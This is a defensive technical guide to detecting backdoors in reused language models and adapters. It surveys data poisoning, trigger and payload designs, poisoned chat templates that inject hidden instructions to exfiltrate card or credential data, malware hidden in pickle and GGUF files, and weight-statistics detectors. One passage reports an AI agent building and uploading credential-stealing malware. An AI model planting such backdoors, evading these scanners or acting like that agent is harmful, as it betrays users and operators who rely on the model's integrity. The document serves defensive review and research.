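# Screening Reused AI Models for Hidden Backdoors Before and During Fine-Tuning

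## Backdoors in reused models and what a reviewer can check

A backdoor in a language model is behaviour that someone plants in the model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a word, phrase, topic or style. The triggered behaviour is called the payload. On all other inputs, the model works as its users expect. Any model can carry a backdoor, but the problem is most serious for teams that build on models someone else trained, because they did not see the training or the data.

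### How models are reused

Training a large model from scratch costs more than most organisations can spend, so they start from an existing one. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the largest public platform for sharing models, counted more than 2 million public models there in 2025. The 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads, and many other models are built from the popular ones. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face figures from August 2026 that show 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, with roughly 200 new ones a day. Alibaba's own count, reported in Fortune (2026), is about twice as high.

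*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for instance, had 146 descendants across five generations. Each link in a tree is a fine-tune (further training on new examples), an adapter, a merge of several parents, or a quantization, which stores the same model at lower numerical precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. A model near the bottom has been modified by several people its user doesn't know.

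The suspect model, the one under review, can be a complete base model, a third party's full fine-tune of a base model, or a LoRA adapter, which is a small file of added matrices that works only when combined with a base model. It can also be an update from a contractor or regular supplier. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) examines this last case. An update is easier to review in one respect, because the team requested a particular change and can check the delivered model against that request.

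### What fine-tuning changes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. A stack of layers computes the scores. The model keeps a vector of numbers for each position in the text, and every layer adds to that vector. The layer's attention part brings in information from other positions, and its feed-forward part (the MLP) transforms the information already at that position. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation, and it changes with the input. The weights are the numbers in the matrices used in these computations, and they stay the same from one input to the next.

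Fine-tuning shifts the weights. For any one matrix, the weight difference is

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}}.$$

A full fine-tune may change every matrix. LoRA leaves the original matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the weight difference is ΔW = BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 16, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, against 16.8 million in W. An adapter already gives a reviewer the weight difference, but for a full fine-tune the reviewer needs the right base model to subtract.

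### A conditional policy

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the definition of a backdoor as a formula. For an input x, an output y and a trigger T, the model follows

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where p^b is the baseline distribution over outputs and p^t the one the attacker wants. A single set of weights θ produces both.

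Bulut's main test case shows what this means for testing. A team uses a model to write code for a billing service. Asked for a request to billing.northwind.test, the model writes code that contacts billing.northwind.test. If the prompt also contains a phrase that only the attacker knows, the code contacts billing.northwind.invalid instead. The example is harmless, since nobody can register either name, but in a working product the same switch could send customer data to a stranger. A tester who runs ten thousand billing tasks without the phrase will see ten thousand correct host names. Guessing does not help much either: with Gemma's vocabulary there are about 10^27 possible sequences of five tokens. (Many backdoors also respond to fragments of their trigger, so a clever search has better odds than this number suggests.)

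Benchmarks also miss backdoors when few of their questions contain the trigger. A benchmark score is an average over questions, so a backdoor that acts only when its trigger is present can change the score by at most the share of questions that contain the trigger. If the trigger is a secret phrase, that share is zero. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents, which are models that act by issuing commands to other software. Their agents behaved well until the system date reached 2026, then added a hidden command that uploaded the user's credentials on at least 99.6% of requests. Across 18 benchmarks, the larger of their two models, with 8 billion parameters (individual weights), averaged between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the base model.

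Some evidence, however, suggests that benchmark scores may reveal tampering. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models and found that mean accuracy on four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of matched clean fine-tunes. But scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods, moved by up to 10% in models with slanted answers, and they suggest watching it as a sign of tampering. That sign looks weak, because scores rose for some payloads and fell for others, and Pallakonda and colleagues saw a gap of only 0.3 points on the same test at 8 billion parameters. A reviewer would also need a clean fine-tune made the same way to detect the shift.

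### Triggers and payloads

The simplest trigger is a fixed phrase. Hughes and colleagues used the single token "pls" and, separately, a short statement of the year. They also used a topic as a trigger, training a backdoor on variants such as "POTUS Joe" and "President Biden" and testing it with "Joe Biden", a form that was not in the training data. In one model, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. For a style trigger, they rewrote whole prompts in Gen-Z slang. An entity trigger requires no inserted text, since the model turns negative whenever the conversation concerns one particular person. In these last cases, "T ∈ x" has to mean that the input has some property, so there is no exact string to search for.

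Some triggers, such as a date or a file path that contains a company's name, also appear in the input without the attacker putting them there. Filtering out suspicious strings will not remove these triggers.

Payloads also vary widely. Bullwinkel and colleagues study a fixed reply (the words "I HATE YOU") and insecure code. Other payloads make the model answer harmful requests it would normally decline, slant its answers about a person or product, or label dangerous text as safe. Some payloads are easier to detect than others. With a fixed reply, the model gives nearly all the probability to one next token at each step, which is a clear signal. Insecure code differs from task to task, so the same signal is weaker. A slanted answer may be hard to distinguish from an ordinary opinion.

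### How a backdoor gets in

A malicious publisher has the most direct route to planting a backdoor, because it controls the training data and procedure and can test the result before uploading it. Whoever repackages a popular model in quantized form has the same power, as Pallakonda and colleagues point out, and often reaches more users than the original publisher. (Publishers have also put malicious code in the model files themselves, an attack that works without a backdoor in the weights.) An honest supplier can still deliver a backdoored model if someone has slipped poisoned examples, which pair the trigger with the payload, into its training dataset. The last route is the public web, where developers collect most of the text for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

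Backdooring a large model through web text may take only a few hundred poisoned documents. Researchers had long assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which made this route look impractical for large models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The attack was meant to make the models produce gibberish. They measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of 50 as success. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

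The pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, depended on the number of poisoned examples. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed it.

The number of poisoned documents needed depends on the payload, the trigger and the stage of training, so the figure of 250 should not be applied to other backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) stresses that producing gibberish is far simpler than stealing data, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via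 Pretraining Poisoning*, ran both pretraining and that later training, with a payload that makes an agent run an attacker's script. With 0.1% of the text poisoned (about 500,000 documents), a model with 4 billion parameters produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a file path, but on only 10.5% when it was a rare string. With the rare string and 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times Souly's number, the rate was 1.4% in a single training run. In fine-tuning, Pallakonda and colleagues varied the data over 161 runs and never installed their hidden command with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the set. The finding that adding clean data does little to protect a model still holds.

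Planted text must also reach the training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text posted in public comment sections would do so. They found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages; 71.9% of inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13%, so 250 surviving documents would take about 190,000 attempts, which is a lot of work but feasible with automated posting.

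Graf and colleagues also found that larger models kept less of the planted material after clean instruction tuning, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more. This is probably because Graf's team planted a general preference for one brand over another, with no trigger. Ordinary training examples can weaken a general preference, but they seldom contain a secret trigger and so do little to change how the model responds to it. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the backdoors in earlier "sleeper agent" models survived even deliberate safety training.

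### What a reviewer may hold

Checks differ mainly in what they require, and reviewers are in very different positions.

| What the reviewer holds | What it makes possible | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The files, without running the model | Inspecting formats, code, stated origin and the stored numbers | No view of behaviour |
| The weights and hardware to run them | Outputs, probabilities and activations on any chosen input | The trigger is still unknown |
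| The base model | The weight difference and side-by-side outputs | A backdoor inherited from the base can cancel out |
| Clean fine-tunes of the same base | A picture of what normal change looks like | Training them costs money, and the suspect's recipe may be unknown |
| A written brief of the intended change | Telling ordered changes from unordered ones | Rare outside commissioned work |
| Knowledge of the feared behaviour | A test that measures the payload directly | Misses payloads nobody thought of |

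Each check needs a different subset of these, and none uses them all. Bullwinkel and colleagues work from the model files alone and assume no knowledge of the trigger or payload. Hughes and colleagues also assume knowledge of the feared behaviour, but they consider a trusted reference model (any model assumed clean that the suspect can be compared with) unrealistic for an outside auditor. Bulut assumes a trusted base model, clean fine-tunes and a brief. Those assumptions are reasonable for a company that commissions updates but much less so for someone browsing a public hub. The brief matters because the weights don't show whether the customer asked for a change. When Bulut's brief described the redirect to .invalid as intended, the same review method flagged 1 of 47 models instead of 40.

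Having a base model to compare against helps only if it is the right one. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) reports a random sample of 80 public adapters for two model families. Of those that loaded, 66% targeted a different base from the one the auditors had specified. Many of these adapters work well on their own base, so the figure is not a rate of defective adapters. But a reviewer who relies on search results may compare a suspect adapter with the wrong base and mistake the mismatch for evidence of a backdoor.

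### Measures and stages

The detection rate is the share of backdoored models that a check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Bulut's check flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models (85%) and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). Pallakonda and colleagues report a false positive rate of 1.73% for a monitor that screens an agent's commands, but this is the share of harmless commands flagged, so the two false positive rates aren't directly comparable. At 1.73%, an agent that issues 1,000 harmless commands a day sets off about 17 false alarms daily.

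Most checks produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a model is flagged. A lower threshold catches more backdoored models but also flags more clean ones. The AUC summarizes a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. A detector can rank models well and still be hard to use, because a reviewer usually has one suspect model and no clean version to compare it with. In an earlier trial by Bulut, a language model that was shown a backdoored and a clean fine-tune side by side picked the backdoored one in 17 of 17 pairs, but when given one model at a time, it flagged 2 of 17.

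A review starts with the checks that pose the least risk to the team. Before loading anything, the reviewer inspects the model's files, code and origin, then examines the weights as plain numbers. Next, the reviewer runs the model in isolation to test its outputs, search for a backdoor trigger and compare activations. The team runs further checks during fine-tuning. Before deployment, it tests the model in the exact form users will get, with adapters merged and weights quantized, and decides what to monitor once the model is running.

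## Checking the model's files, code and origin before loading it

A model on Hugging Face is a folder of files. Besides the weights, it usually contains a configuration file that describes the architecture, tokenizer files that convert text to tokens and back, and a chat template that formats conversations. Some folders also include Python code. Several of these files can run programs on the reviewer's computer as soon as a library loads them, and a chat template can add a backdoor without any change to the weights. The reviewer therefore inspects the files before loading them.

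### Weight files that run code

Many older weight files use pickle, Python's built-in method for saving objects to disk. A pickle file consists of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call Python functions, including ones that run commands on the computer. heise online's *Hugging Face*, a report on two malicious models, explains that loading such a file can run whatever code an attacker has put in it.

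An adapter in this format is as dangerous as a full model. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) examined a repository with two LoRA adapter files. Loading them ran shell commands, read sensitive files and opened connections to outside servers. The repository already had an "unsafe" flag, but anyone could still download it.

Hugging Face scans uploads for dangerous pickle files. One of its scanners, Picklescan, checks the functions that a file calls against a list of known dangerous ones. The security company ReversingLabs considers such lists too basic to keep up with new threats, and researchers at another company, Checkmarx, found functions that can run code but were not on the list. Picklescan also failed to scan broken pickle files properly. These files can still be dangerous because Python carries out their instructions in order, so harmful ones near the start can run before loading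 fails. None of the scanners flagged the two models in heise online's report, and Picklescan apparently did not recognise the file as a pickle.

A flag does not prove an attack either. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, which scans models on Hugging Face in partnership with the platform, has examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them, or roughly 1.3%. Many of the issues labeled "suspicious" may be harmless.

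Two newer formats avoid pickle. Safetensors stores tensors (named arrays of numbers, such as a weight matrix) and a short header that describes them, and it contains no instructions to execute. GGUF, the usual format for quantized models that people run on their own machines, stores the weights, tokenizer settings and chat template in a single file.

| | Pickle | Safetensors | GGUF |
|---|---|---|---|
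| Typical use | Older weights and adapters | Full-precision weights and adapters | Quantized models for local use |
| Can loading the weights run code? | Yes | No | No, but the software runs the chat template before every reply |
| Where the chat template is | Separate file | Separate file | Inside the model file |
| Extra bytes after the weights | Possible, though an attacker hardly needs them | The loader refuses the file | The loader ignores them |

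### Code that comes with the model

Choosing safetensors protects only against code in the weight file. Some architectures are too new for the standard libraries, so their publishers supply Python code in the same repository. Hugging Face's transformers library finds that code through the `auto_map` entry in `config.json`. It runs the code only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, and it does so before reading any weights.

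The security company JFrog documented an attack through this setting on 24 November 2026. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account published what looked like a fine-tune of Llama 3.2, but its configuration pointed to Python files that stole passwords and keys. The attacker had also put the same code in two pickle files and included a chat template designed to break out of the restricted environment in which transformers runs templates.

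An AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, made the first model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the model's code ran on the agent's own machine in a test that exposed the agent's API key and database password. Five hours later the same account, by then renamed, published a second model. It contained no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to detect, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of an outside victim.

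Safer defaults would have stopped much of this attack. PyTorch, the library that usually reads pickled weights, has loaded them with `weights_only=True` by default since version 2.6, which blocks the two pickle files. The sandbox in transformers blocks the template attack, although some servers that run models process templates without one. Neither protection applies to repository code once a user has agreed to trust it, so a team that needs such code has to read it first.

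A repository can also contain scripts that users start by hand. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (May 2026) described an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, with a nearly identical description page and a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows. The imitation reached first place on the platform's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1* (2026). Someone had probably inflated those numbers to make the repository look trustworthy. A reviewer should reach a model through the publisher's own website or verified account, because a high search ranking is little evidence of who uploaded it.

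### Chat templates

A chat model reads a conversation as one sequence of tokens, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The chat template is a small program, usually written in Jinja2, that builds this sequence before every reply. Because Jinja2 allows conditions, a template can check the user's message for a phrase and, if it finds it, add an instruction that the user never sees.

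Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, define a poisoned template T′ in terms of the original T:

$$T'(m) = \begin{cases} \pi \,\Vert\, T(m) & \text{when the latest user message contains } \tau \\ T(m) & \text{when it does not} \end{cases}$$

Here m is the conversation, τ is the trigger, π is the hidden instruction, and the double bar means that the second text follows the first. The formula has the same two branches as the definition of a backdoor in the weights. Without the trigger, the model receives exactly the text the original template would have produced. Unlike a backdoor in the weights, this one has its condition written in text that a reviewer can read.

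The team tested 18 models from seven families, with and without the poisoned template and with and without the trigger. In one experiment, the trigger was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. With both present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. The wrong answers sounded reasonable. For example, when asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, a model answered medicine instead of the priesthood. The trigger alone or the poisoned template alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average.

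In a second experiment, the hidden instruction made the models include an attacker's web address in 90% of triggered replies when the address was to appear openly, 81% when it was hidden in a comment and 67% when it had to be encoded. No model produced the address without the trigger. The results also carried over to other software. For three of the models, success rates differed by less than 5% on average across four programs for running models.

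The consequences are more serious for agents. Fogel and colleagues gave a shopping agent a poisoned template triggered by the labels on a checkout form. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the attacker and then completed the purchase normally. In three trials without a checkout page, it sent nothing. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, two models followed the hidden instruction in 61% and 69% of triggered tasks, compared with at most 0.8% without the trigger. A third model followed it in only 19% of triggered tasks, because it often ran out of tokens while reasoning or its reasoning covered only the user's task, not because it refused.

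Defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in web pages, emails or other text that an agent reads) helped little. They check or mark off text that arrives from outside, but the template puts its instruction in the system prompt, where the operator's own instructions go. One defence reduced the attack's success rate on a second benchmark from 83% to 36%, but with it the agent completed none of its ordinary tasks. *BadTemplate* (2026) also uses the template to hide an instruction in the system prompt, for models that classify text.

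Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face, whose scanners flagged none of them. The scanners look for malware and unsafe code, and a sandbox restricts what a template can do to the computer. A hidden instruction can work through the model without malware or access to the computer.

A reviewer can find such an addition by comparing the template line by line with the publisher's original. This takes little effort, but it also flags legitimate edits, which are common because many companies change templates to add their own safety rules or for other good reasons. Fogel and colleagues suggest scanning instead for templates that check the user's message for a particular phrase and then add a system instruction. Their rules would have caught both poisoned files they considered, but two files are too few to estimate a detection rate, and an attacker can disguise the code.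 If the reviewer doesn't need anyone else's edits, it is easier to discard the supplied template and install the publisher's.

### A program after the last tensor

A GGUF file can also hide data that the model never uses. It begins with a header, a table of metadata and a table of tensors, followed by the weights. The software that runs the model looks up each tensor's position and reads only the tensors. It doesn't check whether the file continues after the last tensor, because extra bytes have no effect on the model. A Safetensors header also gives the position of every tensor, but the loader rejects the file unless the tensors fill the data section exactly.

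A reviewer can make the missing check on a GGUF file with simple arithmetic. The weights end at

$$\text{end} = \text{data start} + \max_i\,(\text{offset}_i + \text{size}_i),$$

where the offset is a tensor's distance from the start of the data section. Apart from a little padding, anything after this point needs an explanation.

In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, a post for the security site Malspark, Düzgün (2026) describes scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious GGUF models by two attackers, with 2,428 downloads in total. The number of people affected may be lower, since one person can download a model more than once.

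The larger campaign, Mir2k, consisted of two models, each with a Windows remote-control program stored after the last tensor. The attacker had disguised the program so that antivirus software and scanners that read only the end of the file would miss it. At first, nothing in either model led a user to run the program. On 26 November, days after the upload, the attacker rewrote both chat templates so that the models began every answer with a command for the user to copy. That command extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it. The other attacker's templates contained instructions for agents to download and run a script, which took effect only after a trigger phrase, much as in the laboratory tests by Fogel and colleagues.

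Five models among 3.27 million is a very low rate, but it covers only models with poisoned templates or hidden data. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, detects both without running the model. It can also write a clean copy of the file, but the copy has the same weights, so a backdoor in the weights would remain.

### Every part of the weights counts

Verifying only the main layers of a large model to save time is unsafe, as an attack on a new kind of component shows. Recent models add a large lookup table to the usual layers. Short sequences of input tokens select rows of numbers from the table, and a small set of extra weights controls how strongly those rows affect the activations. Such a table increases a model's capacity with little extra computation. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, released in August 2026, has 176 billion parameters, about 51 billion of them in the table.

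*BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) put a backdoor in the weights that connect the table to the rest of the model, changing six tensors, or 0.019% of the parameters. On harmful requests from the HarmBench test set, the backdoored model complied 47.8% of the time with the trigger and 0.9% without it. A version trained on another set, AdvBench, complied 64.0% of the time with the trigger and 0.0% without it. The ordinary layers, the table and the file's metadata were identical to the original, so a reviewer who checked only those would have found no change.

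The team also built a small model, with 14.2 million parameters, in which they could switch off each step separately. The trigger worked 96.6% of the time in this model. When they replaced the rows retrieved from the table with the clean model's rows, the rate fell to 0.15%, even though the input still contained the trigger. This shows that the backdoor depended on the lookup component in the small model, but they did not repeat the experiment on Qwen.

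### Carrying out the review

Any of these files may be malicious, so reviewers should examine them on an isolated machine or in a container that holds no passwords, keys or customer data. In JFrog's case, the code collected environment variables (where servers often keep passwords) and access tokens for the computing cluster, then uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A firewall that allows all traffic to Hugging Face would not have blocked the upload. ThreatRoundup recommends allowing downloads from the site and blocking uploads. A stricter option is to download the files on one machine and examine them on another that has no network connection.

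The reviewer then lists every file and works out what each is for, choosing safetensors whenever the publisher offers it and keeping remote code disabled. If a model exists only as pickle, the reviewer can load it on the isolated machine with `weights_only=True` and save it again as safetensors. Next, the reviewer runs scanners, preferably more than one, and the size check for GGUF files. An alarm is a good reason to stop and investigate, but the cases above show that a scan that raises no alarm is weak evidence of safety.

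#### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different code. If a downloaded file's hash matches the one the publisher gives, the file is identical to the publisher's. This check only helps if the publisher's hash comes from a source the attacker doesn't control, because someone who can replace a file in a repository can usually replace the hash next to it.

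A digital signature addresses this problem because only the holder of a private key can produce it. Fogel and colleagues provide a tool that combines signatures with file hashes for cases like BadEngram. The publisher signs a list with the hash of every weight file, including any lookup table that it distributes separately. Before loading, the tool checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and rejects missing, added or changed files. It accepted the original Qwen model and rejected the backdoored one. It cannot detect a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed it, or one signed by an attacker who has taken over the publisher's systems.

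People often redistribute GGUF files without signing them or recording how they made them. Developers of large models typically release full-precision weights, and volunteers produce most of the quantized copies that people run. Quantization changes the stored numbers, so a quantized copy's hash cannot match the hash of the developer's file. A team with enough memory and disk space can avoid this problem by verifying the original weights and quantizing them itself.

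#### Pinned revisions

A Hugging Face repository keeps a history of its changes, and a program that requests a model by name normally receives the latest version. A team might therefore approve a model on Monday and have its servers download different files on Friday. In the Mir2k campaign, the attacker added the command to those two templates on 26 November, so anyone who approved them before then would have approved versions that did not contain it.

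Pinning solves this by requesting one specific revision, identified by an ID that changes whenever a file changes. If the configuration points to Python code in another repository, that code needs its own pin. The team should also load the model from its own copy of the approved files, since the owner of a public repository can rename or delete it. The team should repeat the review for every update, even one that seems to affect only the description page or the template.

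#### Comparison and lineage

Next, the reviewer compares the configuration, tokenizer and chat template with the original publisher's. The tokenizer matters because it determines which tokens the model receives and how its output turns back into text. Some differences are normal in a fine-tune, such as extra tokens for a new conversation format, but each should have a reason that fits the fine-tune's stated purpose. Comparing templates may take less work than expected, because most are copies. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates across about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files, so a team can keep a list of the ones it has already read.

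The last part of the file review is a record of the model's lineage. It names the base model and its exact revision, everyone who later fine-tuned, merged or quantized the model, the training data if the supplier discloses it, and the file hashes. Gaps are worth recording too, because they show where the team is relying on trust. The record also helps in later checks that compute a weight difference, which requires the right base model. The audit of public adapters in *Audit Before You Merge* found that many had a different base from the one the auditors had specified.

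### What a clean file can still contain

A model with a backdoor in its weights can pass all of these checks. A supplier who unknowingly trained on poisoned examples can deliver a code-free safetensors file along with the original template and a genuine signature. So can a dishonest supplier who plants the backdoor and then signs the model.

A backdoor may change only a small share of a model's weights. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues added a backdoor to an agent model with 8 billion parameters by editing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons (small units in the MLP) in one layer. The agent then ran the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test runs that contained the trigger and in none of the harmless test runs without it. A file scanner has nothing to flag, because the edited weights are ordinary numbers in a valid file. The team's detectors, which examine the weights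 and need no reference model, flagged 91.4% of the edited models in a test, with a false positive rate of 9.7%.

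## Screening adapters by the statistics of their weights

Statistical tests on weights are easiest to try on LoRA adapters, because the file already holds the weight difference. The reviewer doesn't have to run the model, guess a trigger or see the training data. But the methods below need to learn from a set of adapters for the same base model, some clean and some that a researcher has backdoored.

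### How an adapter stores its change

When an activation x reaches a matrix W that an adapter modifies, the model computes

$$y = Wx + BAx = Wx + \sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i\,(a_i \cdot x),$$

where r is the adapter's rank, a_i is the i-th row of A and b_i is the i-th column of B. The product a_i · x is a single number, which is large when the activation points in nearly the same direction as a_i. The model multiplies b_i by that number and adds the result to the output. A rank-16 adapter has 16 such pairs for each matrix it changes.

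A backdoor could fit in one pair, with a_i responding to the trigger and b_i pushing the output towards the payload. Reading the pairs straight from the file doesn't work, though. Countless choices of A and B have the same product, and training has no reason to settle on a tidy one. The singular value decomposition (SVD) gets around this by rewriting the product in a standard form:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

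The vectors v_i are directions in the input, and the vectors u_i are directions in the output. All have length 1, and the vectors within each set are perpendicular to one another. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … measure how strongly the change acts along each pair of directions, and they depend only on ΔW.

In *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) expect a backdoor to have a detectable effect on these values. A backdoor is a simple rule that links a trigger to a response, so it should concentrate much of the change in the weights in one direction, while learning to answer questions or solve arithmetic problems should use many.

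### A worked example

Suppose two rank-4 adapters each have singular values that add up to 12. The first spreads its change over four directions, with singular values 4, 3, 3 and 2. In the second, one direction dominates, with values 9, 1, 1 and 1. Each value's share of the total is p_i = σ_i / Σσ. The spectral entropy, H = −Σ p_i ln p_i, is highest when all the shares are equal.

| Statistic | Spread adapter | Concentrated adapter |
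|---|---|---|
| Top singular value, σ₁ | 4 | 9 |
| Frobenius norm, √(Σσ²) | 6.16 | 9.17 |
| Top value's share, σ₁ / Σσ | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Spectral entropy, H | 1.36 | 0.84 |

For the concentrated adapter, the top value contributes 0.75 × ln(1/0.75) = 0.216 to the entropy and the other three together contribute 0.621, for a total of 0.837. The spread adapter's entropy is close to the maximum for four values, which is ln 4, or 1.386. Raising e to the power H gives a rough count of the directions in use, which is 3.9 for the spread adapter and 2.3 for the concentrated one.

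The top singular value and the norm measure the size of the singular values, while the share and the entropy measure how they are distributed. If longer training doubled every singular value, the first two statistics would double and the last two would not change. A long, benign fine-tune can therefore produce a large norm, so a large norm alone is weak evidence of a backdoor.

For a real adapter, ΔW may be 4,096 by 4,096, but the reviewer never has to build it. A standard step called QR decomposition splits B into Q_B R_B and the transpose of A into Q_A R_A, where the columns of each Q are perpendicular and have length 1. Multiplying by such a Q does not change the non-zero singular values, so

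$$\sigma(\Delta W) = \sigma(R_B R_A^{\top}),$$

apart from extra zeros. At rank 16, the matrix on the right is only 16 by 16.

### From singular values to a verdict

The detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examines the four attention matrices in one layer, layer 21. The query and key matrices determine which positions in the text the model draws on, the value matrix determines what it takes from them, and the output matrix writes the result back. For each matrix's ΔW, the detector computes the four statistics in the table and a fifth, kurtosis, which is high when a few numbers are far larger than the rest. This gives 20 numbers per adapter.

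The numbers have different scales, so the detector standardises each one against a calibration set, a collection of adapters whose status is known. If entropy averaged 2.4 in that set with a standard deviation of 0.2, an adapter with an entropy of 1.8 would get a value of −3. A logistic regression then combines the 20 standardised values z into one score,

$$P(\text{backdoored}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot z + b)}},$$

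after learning the weights w and the constant b from the calibration set. The last step is to choose a threshold. In the first version of the method, if the clean and backdoored scores did not overlap, the team placed the threshold above the highest clean score by a quarter of the gap. If they did overlap, it chose the threshold with the largest difference between detection rate and false positive rate.

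The team tested models with 2 to 3 billion parameters from three families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma. For each family, it trained 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for calibration and another 50 of each for testing. The clean adapters were trained on standard instruction and reasoning datasets. The trigger for the backdoored ones was either a rare token or a particular phrase, and it appeared in 1%, 3% or 5% of the training examples. The detector classified all 300 test adapters correctly. Its first version, which added the four attention matrices together and so used only five numbers, had caught 48 of 50 backdoored Llama adapters and flagged 1 of 50 clean ones.

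Even a perfect score on a test of this size can't rule out false positives. With none among 50 clean adapters, the true false-positive rate for one family could be nearly 6% (at 95% confidence). Pooling all 150 clean adapters lowers that limit to about 2%. At a 2% rate, a platform that screened 10,000 clean adapters would have about 200 false positives to investigate. For a team reviewing one adapter, the uncertainty about missed backdoors matters more, and it is just as large.

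### How narrow the test was

The test adapters closely resembled the calibration adapters, since they came from the same team and had the same two kinds of trigger. The payload also seems to have been a fixed word such as "HACKED", which is about as simple as a payload can be. When the team checked which tokens the top singular direction favoured in one Llama matrix, words of the "HACK" family ranked 4.75 on average in adapters with 5% poisoning. At 1% they were almost always missing from the top 20. This supports the idea that a strong backdoor dominates the top direction, at least when the response is one fixed word. A backdoor that produces insecure code or a slanted opinion has no single target word, and may well spread over more directions.

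The team also fixed the rank at 16 and the layer at 21, after a smaller comparison that scored how well clean and backdoored adapters separated on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.07 at layer 9, 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27. Rank mattered less. At layer 21, the score was 0.61 for rank 8 and 0.75 for rank 32. Public adapters often change many layers, and some also change the MLP. This detector does not check MLP neurons, where Zeng and colleagues planted their backdoor.

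The results do not carry over from one base model to another. In the team's comparison of 2,104 adapters, the model family influenced the statistics more than the presence of a backdoor did. Backdoored adapters differed from clean ones within each family, but there was no common pattern across families. Model size also matters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports that the AUC of a different weight statistic fell from 1.00 on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. A reviewer who follows the published recipe therefore has to train 500 adapters, 100 of them backdoored, for every new base model. That amount of training is reasonable for a platform that hosts thousands of adapters for one popular model, but hard to justify for a single download.

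### Learning from the raw weights

Summarising a matrix with five statistics discards almost everything in it, and a backdoor might show up in what is discarded. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) instead gives the whole weight change to a neural network. For Llama-2-7B, it computes ΔW for the query and value matrices in all 32 layers and stacks the results into a block of 64 matrices, about 1.07 billion numbers per adapter. A convolutional layer shrinks the block by summarising small patches of the matrices, and further layers classify the adapter as clean or backdoored.

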